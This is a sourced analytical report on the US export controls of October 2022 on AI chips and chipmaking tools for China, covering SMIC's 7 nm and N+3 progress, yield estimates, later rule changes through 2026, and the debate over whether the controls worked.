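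BIS announced the rule on 7 October. The half that covers chips requires a licence, which BIS will deny by default, to send China any processor that reaches two limits. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* gives the limits as 300 trillion operations per second and a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 is only just covered, since it performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a 600-gigabyte connection. The connection speed matters because training a large AI model takes many chips working together. A fast chip with a slow connection, such as one for video games, could still be sold to China legally.

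The other half restricts the means of making chips. It covers tools for making logic chips with FinFET transistors (in practice, 16 nm and below), working memory at 18 nm and below, and storage chips with 128 or more layers. BIS presumes it will deny licences for Chinese-owned factories and reviews applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. Americans need a licence even to help run an advanced Chinese production line, for example by calibrating a machine. BIS did not restrict older chips, and Estevez said he did not want to impede chips at 28 nm and above.

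This half of the controls also fixed the flaw in the 2020 wording. Approval now depended on what a factory produced, so a supplier could no longer get it by showing that a machine also served older processes. For factories that already made advanced chips, BIS extended the restrictions to much more ordinary equipment, such as inspection and measuring machines. CSIS judged that the US government was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

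### Why a ban on AI chips needs limits on tools

When only the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public, critics called them self-defeating because a ban on Nvidia's chips could, in the long run, create the Chinese competitor it was meant to prevent. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, and its customers stayed partly because so much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. Critics argued that a ban would send those customers to Chinese designers, who had lacked the sales to pay for better products and the users to build up rival software. CSIS thought this reasoning was sound but incomplete.

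A Chinese designer still needs a foundry to make the chip. The October rule applies the foreign direct product rule to foundries everywhere, and since every advanced foundry uses American machines, TSMC cannot make such a chip for a Chinese customer either. That leaves factories inside China, of which SMIC's were the most advanced. If SMIC could buy all the equipment it wanted, it could in time supply what Nvidia no longer did. BIS therefore restricted the equipment, along with the components China might use to build its own.

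The MinerVa chip matters to this argument because it showed that SMIC could make a chip in the same 7 nm class as the A100, though a much simpler one. Without limits on chipmaking tools, the ban on Nvidia's sales would have worked only if SMIC failed to improve.

### Did the discovery cause the rule?

Ryan and Burman (2024) write in the *Global Policy* article *The United States–China 'tech war'* that the October rule "was reportedly prompted by the news in July 2022" about SMIC's chip. The timing makes this plausible, since the toolmakers' letters became public ten days after TechInsights' post and the rule followed within three months. The rule also specifically targeted SMIC's advanced production.

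Most of the rule's content predates the news, however. The National Security Council was considering a test based on what tools could do in December 2021, and Rubio and McCaul proposed their 16 nm threshold the following March. By 7 July, according to Electronics360's *US pushes for equipment restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* (2022), the US government was pressing ASML to stop selling China its older lithography machines as well as EUV. VOA's *U.S. Considers China Chip Making Halt* dates to the next day a Reuters report that the Commerce Department was discussing a ban on tools for Chinese factories at 14 nm and below, the same limit the toolmakers disclosed three weeks later. BIS may have sent its letters to the toolmakers a few days before or after TechInsights' post, but in either case the administration was already discussing the measure.

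Officials' accounts also begin earlier. In 2025, WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. Several of the White House staff behind the rule had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where one of them, Saif Khan, co-wrote an April 2020 paper arguing for controls on chipmaking tools. A former official recalled that work on the tool controls began during the presidential transition of 2020–21. In 2021 the group decided to restrict AI chips as well, because some members expected AI to give a decisive military or economic advantage. Shortly after Estevez took office in spring 2022, two of its members told him that they were planning something big. The article does not mention the MinerVa chip.

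Estevez gave a similar account three weeks after the rule came out. In his opening remarks at CNAS, he said the rule came from a review of China policy he had announced to the Senate and the House in July. The Senate hearing came first, on 14 July (Estevez, 2022, *Statement of Alan F. Estevez*), five days before TechInsights published. His CNAS remarks did not mention the chip either. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes the reasons BIS gave in the rule itself. They concern military decision-making, weapons design and the surveillance of citizens, and do not mention a Chinese advance in manufacturing.

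Official silence about the chip is weaker evidence than the dates, because officials had little reason to advertise that SMIC had got past their earlier rule, and people interviewed three years later may prefer to emphasise foresight. But the chip cannot have prompted measures that the administration was discussing before anyone published the finding. If BIS did begin refusing licences for SMIC's most advanced plants in August 2021, it was worried about them nearly a year before the teardown.

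The discovery could still have affected the administration's timing, or its willingness to act alone. In December 2021 the Commerce Department had insisted on bringing allies along, but in October 2022 the administration went ahead without them. News that SMIC had reached 7 nm would have strengthened the case against waiting. WIRED gives a simpler explanation, that Japan and the Netherlands had not agreed quickly and the White House chose not to wait. At CNAS, Estevez called the unilateral rule "a down payment" that allies had asked for, meant to show them that the United States would bear some of the burden itself.

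## What later chips and production figures show about the controls

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, less than eleven months after the October 2022 rule and while Raimondo was visiting China. TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made its 7 nm processor, the Kirin 9000S, on N+2, the successor to the MinerVa chip's process.

### A much harder chip

A phone processor has to combine general-purpose cores, graphics and dense SRAM, and Huawei also put the 5G modem on the same chip. The MinerVa chip needed almost none of this. According to CSIS, SMIC lacked skill in running the machines it already owned in 2021, and the Kirin shows that it had gained much of that skill by 2023.

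*China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), provides the best evidence on speed. The Kirin uses Arm's A510, a small standard core that Qualcomm also used in a 2022 chip made on a Samsung 4 nm-class process. The two versions performed about equally well for the power they drew. Because the core design is the same, the comparison mostly reflects manufacturing, though Samsung's process was weak.

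The chip gave Huawei a way back into the phone business, which it had nearly lost. US rules had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Early in 2023 it expected to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. After the launch it raised the forecast to about 40 million, roughly half of them with the new chip.

The phone is weaker evidence about the October 2022 rule than its timing suggests. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020 and had stocked up on equipment during the years of loose licensing. Bloomberg reported that the Dutch and American equipment used to make the chip had reached China before the restrictions on it took effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*.

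### Yield and volume in 2023

An industry source told CSIS in 2023 that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined, about a third of them at 7 nm. Others put the 7 nm yield at roughly 50%, compared with 76% for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017. At CSIS's figure of 550 Huawei chips per wafer, SMIC could make about 38 million working chips a year, which would have been enough for Huawei's needs in 2023 but not for the 60 million phones analysts expected Huawei to sell in 2024.

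Other estimates of the yield varied widely. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* warned that it could be as low as 15%. Patel and colleagues had heard from contacts in China that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. They also said that the transistors in TechInsights' images looked clean and that Chinese users reported little variation between phones, but admitted that none of this was conclusive.

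The disagreement matters much more for AI chips than for phones. If 550 chips fit on a wafer, each has an area of about 1.15 cm², and the simple defect model then gives these results:

| Estimate | Defects per cm² | Yield, phone chip | Yield, 600 mm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 0.14 | 85% | 43% |
| CSIS, industry sources | 0.6 | 50% | 3% |
| CSIS, low estimate | 1.65 | 15% | Under 0.01% |

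The model is too harsh on large chips, so actual yields in the last column would be somewhat higher.

US officials doubted that China could make 7 nm chips in volume. Raimondo told a House committee on 19 September 2023 that "we have no evidence they can produce 7 nanometers at scale", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'Upset' Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips 'at scale'* (2023). She didn't define "at scale". By CSIS's figures, SMIC was making tens of millions of chips a year, which is a lot for one phone maker. But that was only about 12,000 wafers a month, and TSMC had passed 100,000 with its first 7 nm process.

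At a later hearing, Estevez called the process "low-yield". When McCaul asked whether SMIC had violated US controls, Estevez answered "potentially, yes". CSIS explains that the foreign direct product rule for Huawei covers chips made with American equipment, no matter when the factory bought it. SMIC could therefore have broken US rules by making Huawei's chip without a licence, even if it had acquired every machine lawfully.

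### From phones to AI chips

Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Huawei's 7 nm AI chip, the TSMC-made Ascend 910, came out in mid-2019, before Nvidia began selling its own, the A100, in 2020. The 2020 rules stopped TSMC from making the Ascend 910 for Huawei, which turned to SMIC for later versions.

Two days before the Mate 60 Pro launch, the chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek said that Huawei's AI processors now matched the A100. He was not a neutral judge, since Huawei staff were working inside his company on the project. In a 2024 letter to Estevez, published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, McCaul cited industry experts who thought SMIC might soon produce more than a million Ascend 910B and 910C chips. This was a forecast, and the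 letter argued for tougher enforcement. Ascend sales wouldn't show how many chips SMIC had made either, because Huawei reportedly held a large stockpile of the TSMC-made versions.

Earlier estimates of what SMIC could produce were far higher. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield would supply over 10 million chips the size of Nvidia's H100 each year. That yield is optimistic. Their own figure for SMIC of 0.14 defects per square centimetre gives a 32% yield in the simple model for a chip of about 8 cm², or between six and seven million chips a year. The calculation also assumes that no wafers are used for phone chips.

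Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, judged that SMIC's limited capacity was a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. SMIC was using 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and telling customers to expect higher prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That percentage includes SMIC's older processes, so it can't be used to work out how many AI chips SMIC made. CSIS's sources had expected SMIC to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined by the end of 2024. Even if SMIC reached that level, it still didn't have enough capacity for its customers in 2026.

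### N+3 and the Kirin 9030

SMIC's best process has also improved, though slowly. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights identified the Kirin 9030, from Huawei's Mate 80 phones, as the first chip it had found that was made on SMIC's N+3 process. The STEEL Team and colleagues measured the chip in detail in June 2026.

Most headlines focused on N+3's metal pitch, which makes SMIC's process look better against Intel's than it is. N+3's tightest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, made on its much newer 18A process. Intel could space its wires more widely because it delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees space among the wires on the front. N+3's transistor density is 38% lower than that of 18A's densest cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*.

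A fairer comparison is TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses EUV for some layers. N+3 reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against TSMC's 107.7 million. SMIC got there in two ways:

- **Tighter dimensions.** It cut the gate pitch from 63 nm in N+2 to 57 nm and the cell height from 252 nm to 228 nm, which together make a cell 18% smaller. Its fins appear to come from quadruple patterning of lines printed 128 nm apart.
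- **A more compact cell.** It places the electrical contact to each gate directly above the transistor, where TSMC's 6 nm process puts it off to one side. This saves height but leaves less room for error.

The extra patterning has drawbacks. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, who expected "significant yield challenges" from the tight wiring. The finished chip performs like the one in an Android flagship from three years earlier. In integer tests, Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

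In 2023 Patel and colleagues expected a "true 5nm based chip" from SMIC in 2025 or 2026, and put the density of such a process at over 130 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 arrived when they expected, but their density estimate was too optimistic by about 13%. TechInsights also found N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei's flagship phone chip in 2020, the Kirin 9000, was made on TSMC's 5 nm process. Five years later, after Huawei had lost access to that process, its best phone chip used a less dense one.

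### How the rules changed after 2022

*Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) describes a flaw in how the October 2022 rule treated lithography machines. The rule covered machines that could print features of 45 nm or smaller, but exporters had to calculate this size with the Rayleigh formula and a k₁ of 0.35. For a DUV immersion machine, that gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm, so the rule covered none of these machines, although they can print 38 nm features.

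Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September, though the Netherlands allowed deliveries under existing licences until the end of the year. Chinese buyers used the delay to import more equipment. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* analysis showing that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023.

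The Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine lines up one layer with another. The rule left out ASML's 1980Di, which belongs to the series TSMC used to make its first 7 nm chips. In October 2023 BIS raised the limit to 2.4 nm, which included the 1980Di. It also claimed authority over foreign lithography machines with any American content, where the threshold had been 25%. But it loosened the wording of some other controls, which had covered tools "capable of" advanced production and now covered only tools "designed for" it, a distinction similar to the one that had weakened the 2020 listing.

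BIS updated the AI chip limits at the same time. Nvidia had kept selling to China by slowing the connections on its chips to 400 gigabytes per second, below the rule's threshold of 600, without changing their computing power. BIS replaced the connection test with a limit on performance density, which relates computing power to chip area.

Two later rules dealt with other things a Chinese AI chip needs. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, and extended its controls to more foreign-made tools, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries outside China to presume that an advanced logic chip made at 16 or 14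 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

The US has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip than the A100, case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In November it tightened the foundry rule. The new rule mainly covers Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres, but it also leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that BIS has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The foundry change was meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, according to 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026).

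The rule took effect on 19 November. Three days later, Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that designers now had to prove their chips complied, because a foundry could no longer rely on the customer's specifications. The reported pause affected chips for phones, televisions and cars. If it lasts, some of those designers will probably turn to SMIC, which would bring it more revenue and a longer backlog of orders.

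### The dispute over what this proves

Patel and colleagues declared in September 2023 that the controls had failed. Their strongest argument was that SMIC was buying equipment for 28 nm production, which remained legal, and using it for 7 nm. Most 7 nm machines can plausibly be used for 28 nm too. They cited no documents, and CSIS heard conflicting accounts. One industry source called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant". Others said that rumours of complete machines being diverted were entirely false, and that third parties had diverted the parts.

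Allen, who wrote that CSIS analysis, and Fuller conclude instead from much of the same evidence that the controls came late and had gaps. Fuller's sources said that SMIC's orders for its older factories included tools that only its advanced Shanghai plant could plausibly use, and that it bought spare parts through vendors, including one next door to its Beijing factory. McCaul's letter adds that BIS could refuse a tool for the advanced plant and approve the same tool for another SMIC factory connected to it by a bridge that carries wafers.

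Much of the equipment and development behind the Mate 60 Pro chip came before October 2022, so Fuller goes too far in calling the chip "a direct result of loose licensing" after that date. His argument works better for production volume, since SMIC needed more machines to expand. By comparison, BIS put the memory-chip maker YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022 with a presumption of denial for everything, and applied it strictly. YMTC had to shelve its most advanced product, at least for a time, while SMIC faced looser treatment and kept advancing.

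Critics also argue that controls hurt American companies and push China to replace them. Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher made a version of this argument in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), partly in response to the MinerVa find. They doubted that restricting older tools would do much damage to Chinese innovation and wanted the United States to focus on advancing its own technology.

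Fuller reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of Chinese foundries' purchases of deposition equipment rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that growth came before the October 2022 rule, though after the US added Huawei and SMIC to its Entity List, and it was mostly in equipment for older processes. Chinese toolmakers had no commercial presence in lithography.

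Allen answers that China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States imposed no controls, and that YMTC had more than 800 people working to replace American suppliers from 2019, before any significant control applied to it. The YMTC example is weaker than he suggests, because by his own account the company acted out of fear of future controls after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. He accepts that the controls made China want self-sufficiency more, but makes the better point that wanting it doesn't enable China to build lithography machines.

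One can still argue that the controls limit how many chips China can make and at what cost. CSIS overstated this case in 2023, when it expected 7 nm production with DUV to be unprofitable and unsustainable and thought that going below 7 nm was out of the question without EUV. Since then, SMIC has moved to a denser process and its quarterly profit has nearly tripled to $479 million, although it could still be losing money on its most advanced chips.

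The Chinese government can also cover high costs. CSIS calculated that, at $10,000 per wafer, $4.2 billion a year would buy the entire output of a 7 nm factory making 35,000 wafers a month. Money is less useful against a shortage of machines or a high rate of faulty chips, and the evidence that the controls work is much stronger for these problems. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, and that the ban on advanced chips was. If SMIC had been able to make enough good substitutes, he would have had little reason to complain, and fifteen chip designers would not have been competing for SMIC's capacity two years later.
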